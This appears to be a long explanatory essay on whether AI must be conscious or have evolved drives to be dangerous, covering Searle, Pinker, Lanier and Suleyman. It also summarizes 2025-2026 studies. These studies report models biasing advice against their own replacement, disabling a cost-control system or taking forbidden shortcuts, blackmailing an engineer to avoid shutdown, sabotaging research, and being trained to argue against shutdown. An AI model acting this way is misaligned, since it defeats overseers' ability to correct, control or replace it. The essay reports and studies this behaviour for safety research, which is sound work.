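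One way to test whether something has a functional goal is to put an obstacle in its way. A ball rolling downhill stops when it hits a wall. But if someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the heating on longer, and the room stays close to the chosen temperature.

| | Felt desire | Evolved drive | Functional goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | A steady temperature |
| Chess program | Almost certainly not | No | Winning the game |
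| Bear | Very probably | Yes | Finding food, protecting cubs |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Many |

A thermostat barely counts as pursuing a goal, because it can only switch the heating on or off. A chess program has many more ways to reach its goal, and if an opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. This makes the program much harder to stop, although it probably feels no more than the thermostat does.

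John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that any theory must be false if it gives "that hunk of metal on the wall" beliefs in the sense that people have them. He was surely right, but saying that a thermostat has a functional goal is a much weaker claim. It is only a prediction about what the heating will do when the window opens.

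Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's reply to Searle, used bears as an example. People can predict what bears are likely to do without knowing whether bears are conscious. Learning that bears are conscious might change how people ought to treat them, but it would not obviously change the safety advice for hikers.

In people, the three usually, but not always, occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. A smoker may sincerely want to quit and still buy cigarettes every morning. The smoker's habits are a better guide to tomorrow's purchase than the smoker's feelings.

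### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and died in September 2025, according to Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025). His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014. It covered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who studies information. His case against Bostrom runs as follows:

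1. Computation exists only relative to an observer.
2. Programs therefore have no consciousness.
3. Without consciousness there is no real motive.
4. A machine without motives will not set out to destroy us.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

Searle relied on a distinction between things like mountains and molecules, which exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and things like money and marriage, which exist only because people treat certain things as money or as a marriage. He put the computations of machines in the second group. Ned O'Gorman, a professor of communication, explained the distinction in The Hedgehog Review (2014).

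Searle argued that when a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really takes place in that person's mind, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that count as addition because people interpret them that way. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes this passage at length and calls it a semantic quibble. The blogger wrote that if a machine could argue with people about whether it was intelligent, it would hardly matter what they chose to call it.

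Searle had taken the idea much further in earlier work. In a passage quoted by IEET, a technology think tank's website, he wrote that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure.

The wall is a poor example. When someone presses a key, a computer running Wordstar puts the right letter on the screen. To find the same response in the wall, an observer would have to wait for the molecules to move and then invent a way of reading them that gave the right letter. The computer's wiring handles every key without an invented reading. So whether the computer is running Wordstar depends partly on the machine, not only on the observer.

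Floridi made a similar point in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but that sand is never food. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, including the information in books and computers. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) sided with Searle, writing that an enormous amount of talk about information confuses what is really in a system with what people project onto it.

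The dispute matters less for Bostrom's argument than it may seem. Searle accepted that the electrical changes in a computer are real whether or not anyone interprets them. Those changes can open valves, transfer money and steer missiles, and a missile would still reach its target if nobody interpreted its guidance system as computing anything.

### Whether a program can be conscious

Searle's second premise follows from the first. Consciousness does not depend on an observer, since a toothache hurts whatever other people think. If computation does depend on an observer, then running a program cannot make something conscious.

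Searle had an older and more famous argument for the same conclusion. In the 1980 paper, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he could not read, and a set of rules in English. He used the rules to choose which symbols to pass out in response to those that came in. With good enough rules, his answers would look like those of a native speaker, but he would not understand them. A computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacked, so it would not understand Chinese either.

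Some researchers at Berkeley answered that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese. The argument has never been settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that by the mid-1990s philosophers and scientists had published well over 100 articles about it.

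Even if Searle is right about the Chinese room, he has shown only that a program is not enough by itself to produce understanding or consciousness. The machine that runs the program might still be conscious because of something else about it. Searle himself wrote that people are machines that think, and that a machine made of different materials might think too.

In the review he compared the brain to the heart. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but engineers found that they could build an artificial heart that does, without using muscle tissue. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much of the brain's chemistry an artificial brain would need. His conclusion that today's computers are not conscious therefore also depends on the claim that silicon chips lack whatever in the brain produces consciousness, which is plausible but not shown by either of his arguments.

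### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if Searle was right that no computer is or ever will be conscious, the rest of his argument depends on whether "motive" means a felt desire or a functional goal.

| Meaning of "motive" | Without consciousness there is no motive | Without a motive, a machine will not destroy us |
|---|---|---|
| Felt desire | True | Does not follow, because machines can do harm without feeling anything |
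| Functional goal | False, because a chess program has one | More plausible, although accidents could still happen |

Neither meaning of "motive" makes both steps true. The argument seems to work because a reader can easily take the word in the first sense at step three and the second at step four.

Peter Levine, a professor of civic life at Tufts University, agreed with Searle in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, writing that computers will not want to rule us "because they won't want anything". He thought they were no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs. But unlike a table, a chess program finds a new plan when its opponent spoils the old one, so the opponent has to outwit it.

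Searle's earlier work also provides an example against him. Researchers at Yale had suggested that a computer would understand things if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot, receiving symbols without knowing that they came from a camera and sending out others without knowing that they moved the arms. He concluded that the robot would have no mental states at all. But he did not deny that it could hammer nails, as the Yale researchers had imagined, and such a robot could also hit a person without knowing what a person is.

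In the review, Searle said it was easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. He therefore accepted that machines without consciousness could kill everyone, and denied only that they would do so "on their own".

This leaves out the case that worried Russell and Bostrom, in which a machine hurts people while pursuing the objective it was given, though nobody ordered it to and it has no wish to. The machine that left the town without water is one example. Bensinger gave a real one, on a much smaller scale, in which a program did harm without malice or orders to do so. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

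### The replies by Hibbard and Häggström

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Searle before the printed date of the issue. Searle had written that if the inner mental processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014) took the opposite view in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, although nobody supposed the cars could feel anything.

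The car example shows that harm doesn't require consciousness, but not that the harm could be enormous, since a car can kill only a few people at a time. Hibbard was thinking of machines that would run the whole world economy and keep everyone company. He wrote that such a machine might deceive itself about what it observes, or interfere with the source of its approval. For instance, a machine that scores points when people approve of it might score more easily by changing the people than by doing what they want. He added that people might use superintelligent machines to compete with one another, and that the competition would make them careless about these dangers.

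The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacked the argument at a different point. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he noted Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A particular woman can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league, or to want to wipe out humanity. A program that copied her in this way must then be able to develop states that lead to the same behaviour, even if it felt nothing. Häggström called these states "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", the "z" standing for "zombie".

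His more practical example is a chess program that improves by playing many fast games against itself and adjusting the values it gives to different positions. It may give a high value to certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. It then tends to move its rooks there, although no one programmed it to do so. Searle could say that this is only a z-desire, but the program's opponent still has to respond to the moves.

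This is a good answer to the claim that programs can only have goals people put there, but it does not show that a program is likely to acquire a goal dangerous to people. The chess program favours the c-file because that helps it to win, and someone who fears a superintelligence has to explain why harming people would similarly help it.

### The person on the chessboard

Searle argued that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, did not literally play chess. In his view, a player has to be conscious of playing and of such things as a threat to the queen, and Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. According to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, the philosopher Alva Noë made the same claim about Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* against human contestants. Noë wrote that Watson answered no questions and that people used it as they use clocks.

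Bensinger imagined someone trapped on a life-size chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. If the knight can win the game by capturing whatever stands on this person's square, Deep Blue will almost certainly make the move. The person should get off the square even if a philosopher beside the board explains, perhaps correctly, that the machine is not really playing, does not know that anyone is there and bears the person no ill will.

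The best escape route would be the same even if the philosopher were wrong and Deep Blue enjoyed every capture. It depends on which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so.

The Deep Blue example has limits, because a chessboard is much simpler than the world. Deep Blue searched only among legal chess moves, so it could never have saved a lost game by threatening its operators. A machine as good at rearranging the real world as Deep Blue was at chess would need far more general abilities. Bensinger admitted that nobody could rule out that a machine would need consciousness to plan as well as a person.

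That possibility offers a better defence of Searle's conclusion than the one he chose. If good planning requires consciousness, and no program can be conscious, then no program will ever be capable enough to threaten humanity. But Searle could not easily have used this defence, since he had admitted that a program might duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. The defence has also become much harder to believe, because the AI systems of 2026 can complete long programming projects and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Either these systems are conscious, in which case Searle was wrong about computers, or much planning and reasoning is possible without consciousness.

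### Bostrom on consciousness

Bostrom had tried to keep this dispute out of his book. As MIRI pointed out, he called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a note, he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something, but added that the question seemed irrelevant to the book. Searle's review mentioned neither passage.

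Bostrom's earlier definition had also left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences. In *Consciousness*, Vinding argues that the question cannot stay open if the definition requires a machine to outdo people in practically every field. Bostrom listed social skills among those fields, and some of those skills may depend on having feelings. But a machine without feelings could still design weapons or break into computers.

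The philosopher David Chalmers avoided the problem by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked members of an online forum whether many of them were wasting their time on AI if Searle was right. One reply quoted Chalmers, who wrote that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

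The same commenter criticised Searle for comparing human thought with a spell-checker and concluding that it never makes sense to attribute psychological states to a computer. A spell-checker does so little that its lack of psychological states is weak evidence that every possible program must lack them.

### Hatred, blame and intention

Searle's premises do matter to other questions. If computers have no consciousness, they cannot hate anyone, and a film in which machines rebel because they resent their masters describes something impossible. His review is a good reply to people who fear that kind of rebellion, and also to Warwick's talk of machines that keep slaves, if that means machines that enjoy having power over people.

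Blame, at least in its ordinary sense, also depends on consciousness. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, resenting the car makes little sense, and punishing it would be pointless. The people who designed, sold or used it have to answer for the death. If an unconscious machine killed someone, it would not be murder, because murder requires an intention.

Oxford's Practical Ethics blog illustrates this with a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which Weizenbaum had explained how to build in 1976. In principle, it could run a program that converses like a person and might produce a hurt reply to an insult. Few people would feel obliged to apologise to such a computer. But if the program produced instructions for a bank transfer and someone sent them to the bank, the bank would transfer real money.

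O'Gorman had a different reason not to be reassured by Searle's review. He wrote in The Hedgehog Review that people already behave as though computers have beliefs and desires, and that this was more dangerous than any future machine that really had them. A month later, Lanier centred his talk on the same worry.

### Lanier on hidden work

When Lanier called AI a myth in November 2014, his main example was translation software. Researchers had tried for about three decades to find a compact set of rules that, with two dictionaries, could translate one language into another, but they failed. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got much better results by matching phrases in a new document with phrases in a huge collection of human translations.

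The companies then presented the software as a clever machine, though its skill came from millions of translators. The translators had to keep supplying new examples, because slang and current events change every day. Lanier argued that the software still needed translators, whereas the car had made the makers of buggy whips unnecessary. But the software's owners did not pay the translators for their examples, and the translators' incomes were falling. He compared this to ancient labourers building pyramids for a god but in practice serving the priests.

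This is a strong argument about who should get the money, but a weaker argument that AI is not dangerous, since a system can be powerful no matter where its skill came from. The description also fits AI less well than it did in 2014. Today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but they have produced mathematical proofs that nobody had written before.

Lanier also thought the myth made people too trusting. He said, for example, that Netflix's recommendations distracted viewers from how few films it had. He expected software like this to lead to "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet". People would follow its advice about what to read or whom to date with no way to tell whether the advice was good.

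### Testing the drone example

In an argument separate from the one about translators, Lanier said that killer drones would be equally deadly whether teenagers or an AI sent them out. He added that, with enough drones, even "an utterly random process" could send them out.

His claim about the random process is easy to test. Suppose 100 drones attack a town with 100 buildings, and the police have protected 90 of them. If each drone chooses a building at random, about 10 will reach an unprotected one. If a controller finds out which buildings are unprotected and sends every drone there, all 100 will get through, and the same drones will do about ten times as much damage.

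Teenagers could also find the unprotected buildings, so Lanier's comparison between people and an AI works better here. But teenagers are easier to stop. The police can arrest them, and some will lose their nerve or quarrel, whereas a program with copies on many computers has none of these weaknesses.

Lanier was right that fewer drones would mean fewer deaths whoever controlled them. Restricting dangerous equipment is useful even if we can't tell whether the next attacker will be a person or a machine. But one reason he gave for not worrying about the controlling program was that no AI was yet good enough to run the drones. Unlike Searle's argument, that reason depended on the technology of 2014 and could become outdated.

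### Suleyman's position

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, agrees with Searle that machines are not conscious but still fears them. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) called AIs "internally hollow" and wrote that they do not feel or suffer and have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". He also described controlling something more capable than all of humanity as a far greater challenge than any people have faced. In a Reuters interview carried by Cyprus Mail under the title *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (2026), he called control of a superintelligence the greatest challenge of the century.

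Suleyman's position is consistent, though Searle would have found it strange. Suleyman denies that AIs feel desires. He also denies that they have evolved drives, since they have no body to keep alive. But he does not deny that they have functional goals. He says they "accomplish goals set by humans", and a system that can do that can also accomplish the wrong goals.

The essay mainly attacked Anthropic for writing, in the guidelines it uses to train Claude, that it was not sure whether the model's interests matter morally. Suleyman argued that a model trained on such a document will naturally express uncertainty about its own feelings, and that this is evidence of nothing. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes him as saying that an AI has "no neutral self-expression". His point is fair, but it applies equally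 to a model trained to deny having feelings.

He also argued that a machine that believes it is conscious and has rights may be impossible to control. Taken literally, this contradicts his claim that AIs are hollow, because in Searle's sense a hollow machine cannot believe anything. The argument makes sense if "believes" describes behaviour. A model trained on text about its right to freedom might act like someone who demands freedom, even if it feels nothing.

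Experiments are needed to determine whether training of this kind makes models harder to control, and the essay's main example does not settle the question. Suleyman cited the break-in at Hugging Face and asked readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. But by his own account, the agents caused serious trouble while trying to get a high score on a test, without any such belief.

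Suleyman's view of AI consciousness has become less absolute. In November 2025 he said that AIs are not conscious "and they can't be", according to The Free Press Journal's *They’re Not Conscious and They Can’t Be*, which traced his opinion to Searle's theory, biological naturalism. In 2026, Business Today's *Stop AI development if…* reported that he had still seen no evidence of consciousness in AI but would change his mind if some appeared. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call on everyone to stop developing AI until they could remove the consciousness.

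Stopping would make sense if the main danger came from machines with feelings, but a machine without them may also resist being turned off, simply because it could not then finish its task. Suleyman raised the same danger when he told Reuters that teaching Claude it might deserve welfare would make it harder to turn off.

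## The objection that only evolution produces a wish to dominate

Searle denied that a computer can want anything. Steven Pinker, in his Edge essay of January 2015, had no trouble with the idea of machines that think and pursue goals. Pinker described thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". But he did not believe that greater intelligence would make a machine ambitious. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

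1. Goals are separate from intelligence.
2. The wish to dominate comes from natural selection.
3. People design machines, so machines do not evolve.
4. Machines will therefore not seek power unless someone builds that wish into them.

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. He wrote that in tyrants and serial killers, the goal came from natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He accused the pessimists of projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. He noted that few of them imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

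The second premise has to be stronger than it looks, because Pinker's argument requires natural selection to be the only source of the wish to dominate. If there is another source, machines might get the wish from it. Studying animals cannot show that there is no other source, because natural selection produced all of them.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave better evidence about animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Male Asian elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but the females do not seek dominance. The two sexes of a species are about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and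 LeCun and Zador pointed to testosterone.

Joscha Bach started from the same premises but was less reassured. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) called intelligence a toolbox that contains no motives, and traced the human desire for power to primate evolution. But he expected machines to take on the motives of the organisations that use them, at least at first. AI would then make a company better at its business even if that business harms people. On this view, Pinker's exception is a large one, because companies and armies have strong reasons to build machines that compete.

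### The 2015 Edge question

Pinker and Bach were answering the same Edge question as Norvig and Dietterich. The nearly 200 essays fill 541 pages in book form. The physicist Freeman Dyson (2015) wrote only a few sentences, saying that he did not believe thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future and that, if he was wrong, his thoughts about them were irrelevant.

MIRI's collection of extracts covers 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. It represents the range of opinion well but doesn't show how many people held each view. Edge chose the contributors, and its invitation quoted Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race. Many contributors wrote about topics other than motives, and four of the 32 essays were by MIRI advisers or staff.

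| Contributor | What thinking machines would want |
|---|---|
| Roger Schank, AI researcher | Nothing of their own, because computers do not have human needs |
| Bruce Schneier, security specialist | Not survival, unless people program them to want it |
| Joscha Bach, cognitive scientist | Whatever the organisations that use them want |
| Joshua Bongard, roboticist | Whatever people tell them to do |
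| Dirk Helbing, social scientist | To cooperate, following better ethics than ours |
| Alexander Wissner-Gross, physicist | More freedom of action, which would lead them to treat people well |
| Steve Omohundro, computer scientist | To stay switched on and gain computing power and money, because these help with other goals |
| Daniel Hillis, computer designer | Power, both physical and computational |

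Schneier agreed with Pinker that machines would lack the evolved drives that make people dangerous, but he thought this would also make machines harder to govern. The law deters people because they fear punishment and shame, and a machine that does not mind being destroyed has no such reason to obey.

Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines, which hosted the 1992 workshop Vinge described. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) expected machines to be "ambitious, hungry for power", and compared them to corporations and governments. People design these institutions to serve the public, but the institutions develop goals of their own and never work exactly as intended. Hillis thought the institutions were still worth having, since billions of people could not eat without them.

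His comparison is a problem for Pinker, because corporations did not evolve from primates. But they consist of people, who did, and they also go through a kind of selection, though not a biological one. Companies that make no money go bankrupt, so those that remain are mostly the ones that pursued profit, whatever their founders wanted.

Something like evolution could also happen to machines. Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin (2015), who study psychology and organisations, imagined machines that control their own supply of electricity and bandwidth. The survivors would be those programmed to improve their own efficiency, and they would compete for resources and form alliances. Tracy and Laurin hoped that such machines might also develop empathy.

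Selection of this kind can work without anyone noticing. Suppose a company runs thousands of AI agents and shuts down 10% of most kinds each month. A few agents happen to behave in ways that make managers reluctant to shut them down, so the company shuts down only 5% of those. It replaces the lost agents by copying ones that are still running. If the agents that managers are reluctant to shut down start as 1% of the total, they will make up half after about seven years. Nobody has designed them to protect themselves, and they need not know that they are doing so. The company could prevent this by copying each replacement from an approved original instead of from the survivors.

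### Which warnings the objection defeats

Pinker's objection is a good answer to any warning based on the idea that clever machines will resent their masters or want power for its own sake. Warwick's warning is the clearest example, and most film robots are given such motives too.

The objection does not apply to the warnings of Wiener and Russell, or to Hawking's later ones, which concern machines that do harm while pursuing a goal people gave them. Pinker replied to that worry by arguing that engineers would have time to add safeguards, which depends on the speed of progress and not on evolution.

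The objection also doesn't rule out deliberate misuse, since a machine with no wish to dominate could still kill on human orders. Pinker thought such a disaster unlikely because a malevolent inventor would need technical brilliance, a team of loyal and secretive helpers, and a great deal of luck, and the chance of having all three was small. LeCun and Zador were more worried. They wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command.

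Bostrom accepts Pinker's first premise, and much of *Superintelligence* depends on it. If intelligence does not produce bad goals, it does not produce good ones either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, illustrated this in his Edge essay with two possible futures, one full of varied and mostly happy minds and the other full of paperclips. If a mind ranks the happy future higher, he suggested, that ranking enters its calculations at some point, and a slightly different mind could reverse the ranking there and keep everything else, including its intelligence.

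The premise therefore counts as much against Helbing and Wissner-Gross, who expected intelligent machines to work out that they should be kind, as against Warwick, who expected them to work out that they should rule.

### How training differs from design

Pinker's third premise fits Deep Blue, whose engineers specified what counted as winning, but it fits today's language models less well. Engineers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on examples of good answers and reward responses that people or automatic checks prefer. The engineers choose the text and the rewards, but they do not write the model's motives line by line.

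A model could pick up unintended motives in two ways. The first is from its training text, most of which was written by people, who have evolved drives. They write about ambition and the fear of death, and tell stories about machines that have both. A model that learns to continue such writing might learn to act like the characters in it. The second is through rewards. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, much as natural selection spreads useful traits, although the model does not have to survive or reproduce. If getting round obstacles earns rewards, a model might learn to treat a person who interrupts it as another obstacle.

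Neither possibility shows that models want power. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models have stable preferences and whether they act to protect themselves.

### What models choose to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. Most earlier researchers had only asked models what they would prefer. In one experiment, a model chose between a job and a version exactly twice as long, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. The models tended to avoid the longer job more when the work was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models.

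In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and almost all of them preferred questions that called for the kind of writing they produce when they can choose the subject. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on subjects of their own choice. Memory was the most common theme, and a program that sorted the essays by tone labelled 84% of them "contemplative".

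Preferences are incoherent if someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When choosing questions, more capable models showed such circular preferences less often. The trend weakened when Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position.

Wang and colleagues argued that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since AI companies want to sell machines that do tedious work. This is evidence against Pinker's assumption that machines have only the motives someone gives them, but not evidence of ambition, because the models had no opportunity to gain power. The researchers could not say which stage of training was responsible because they had no access to versions of the models from just after pretraining. Imitation is an obvious candidate, since people often complain about dull work online.

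Models behaved much less consistently when the choice concerned their own fate. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, rated from 0 to 10 for severity. In another version, picking 2 earned free time. A model that cared about being deleted should give up points as the penalty becomes more severe.

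Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, only 5 showed a coherent pattern, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The threats were hypothetical and the models could answer only with a digit, so perhaps they did not treat the penalties as real. Still, a strong general fear of shutdown should have produced a clearer result.

### Whether models protect themselves

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for self-protection without asking them about it. They told a model that it was the system a company was using, showed it test scores for a possible replacement and asked whether the company should switch. They then told the same model that it was the replacement and showed it the same scores. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points. A model could reasonably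 advise against switching for a small improvement, but it should give the same advice in both roles.

They repeated this with 23 models and 1,000 scenarios. Thirteen of the models reversed their advice in their own favour more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of xAI's Grok 4. When facing replacement, models often invented drawbacks to switching, but they dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the replacement. When they judged the scores as outsiders, their advice was usually closer to what they had said as the replacement, so the bias arose mostly when they were the system facing replacement.

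However, the prompt assigned both roles, so a model told that it is the existing system may simply be arguing that system's case, as a lawyer does for a client, rather than protecting itself. Telling one model to accept replacement reduced its rate from about 77% to 32%. The results of a further test with real product names look more like a model favoring its own brand than fear of being replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time.

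Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models tasks closer to ordinary work. In one task, a model had to save the results of a computing job before a cost-control system stopped it. The model could export the results, request more time or disable the cost-control system. Other tasks offered shortcuts such as taking another team's budget. In most versions, the rules forbade the shortcut.

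The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of them. Blocking the official route raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern is more consistent with a model trying to finish its job than with one that has a general wish to survive.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, and the review covered only models available up to mid-2025, so newer models may be better or worse.

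### What models learn from stories about AI

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in tests set at a fictional company would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude had done this. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or other training might have done so. The third possibility was that its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, had not prepared it to act as an agent, so in an unfamiliar situation it would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

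Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the third explanation was largely right. Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might, probably because its training data included a lot of science fiction. They found that training it on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

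In a separate experiment, about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. This difference would be surprising if the misbehaviour came from something like an animal's survival instinct, because explanations do not usually remove a fear of death.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested more directly how reading affects models by training small ones from scratch on different collections of text. They removed most discussion of AI from one collection. They added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to two others, showing AIs behaving badly in one and well in the other. They then asked the models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of situations, such as designing their own successor. These questions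 came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| Text used in training | Unsafe choices, situations in the documents | Unsafe choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Models learn from what people write about AI, including scientists' warnings, so the warnings may have made models slightly more likely to behave as the scientists feared. But adding bad examples had only a small effect, which did not spread to other situations. After the usual further training, the model trained on extra bad stories made fewer unsafe choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggested that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily when the earlier data contained many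 examples of it. Silence about the dangers would therefore be a poor remedy, and adding good examples worked much better.

Models may also learn to protect themselves partly through reward training on mathematics and coding. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cites this suggestion from researchers at Palisade, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, but the evidence for it is thin. In Anthropic's experiments, reward training made Claude behave better. But blackmailing an engineer in a story and bypassing a shutdown command to finish a calculation may have different causes.

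Developers can also produce self-protective behaviour on purpose, using ordinary training material. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on short conversations where an AI explained why its continued operation mattered. The models then argued against shutdown in longer conversations too, citing unfinished work and lost knowledge of their users. This somewhat supports Suleyman's worry about teaching models that their interests matter. But in the example the researchers quoted, the model only argued its case and did not refuse or deceive anyone.

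### The objection that models only imitate characters

A sceptic can reply that a language model threatening an engineer is no more afraid of death than an actor playing Hamlet. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a technical version of this idea. They proposed that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

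In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The earlier researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim was learning to make sentences, but when he studied the films he found that Nim was often copying his teachers. A model has far more to copy, because it is trained on millions of human conversations.

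The comparison with an actor is a good reason not to infer a felt desire or an evolved drive from a model's words, but it does not show that the model has no functional goal. Unlike threats made on stage, threats that a model sends from a real email account are real, whatever character it is playing. Characters can also be unstable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites studies in which models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality changed with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions.

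Something inside a model does seem to guide its choices across the different characters it plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of two models as they chose between tasks, and found a pattern that predicted their choices. In one of the models, strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the choice. A pattern found while the model was playing a helpful assistant also predicted its choices when it was playing an evil character, although the two characters tended to have opposite preferences. The character determined what the model preferred, but the preference influenced its choices in much the same way for both.

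Imitation may make a model harder to keep safe. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the other characters the model could play.

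## The reply that danger needs goals, not desires

Searle thought a computer could not want anything, and Pinker thought a machine would have no ambition unless someone gave it one. The main reply to both is that a machine could get a motive to harm people from its task. A machine that must be running to succeed has a reason to stay running. If money, electricity or computing power would help it succeed, it has a reason to acquire them too. These are called instrumental goals because the machine pursues them only to achieve something else.

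According to this reply, a machine can be dangerous without feelings or an evolutionary past, as long as it has functional goals and can predict how an interruption would affect its task and act on that prediction. A thermostat has a functional goal but can't make such predictions, so it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first detailed version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design, he wrote, will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

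The systems Omohundro describes work out what their goals require, though his word "drives" can suggest evolved urges such as hunger. His definition also allows for engineers to counteract these drives if they do so deliberately.

Omohundro expected that a goal-seeking system would study its own workings and improve itself. It would then state its goals precisely, as a utility function, and usually protect that function from changes. He discussed exceptions in which a system would have reason to modify its own utility function. He then discussed how systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

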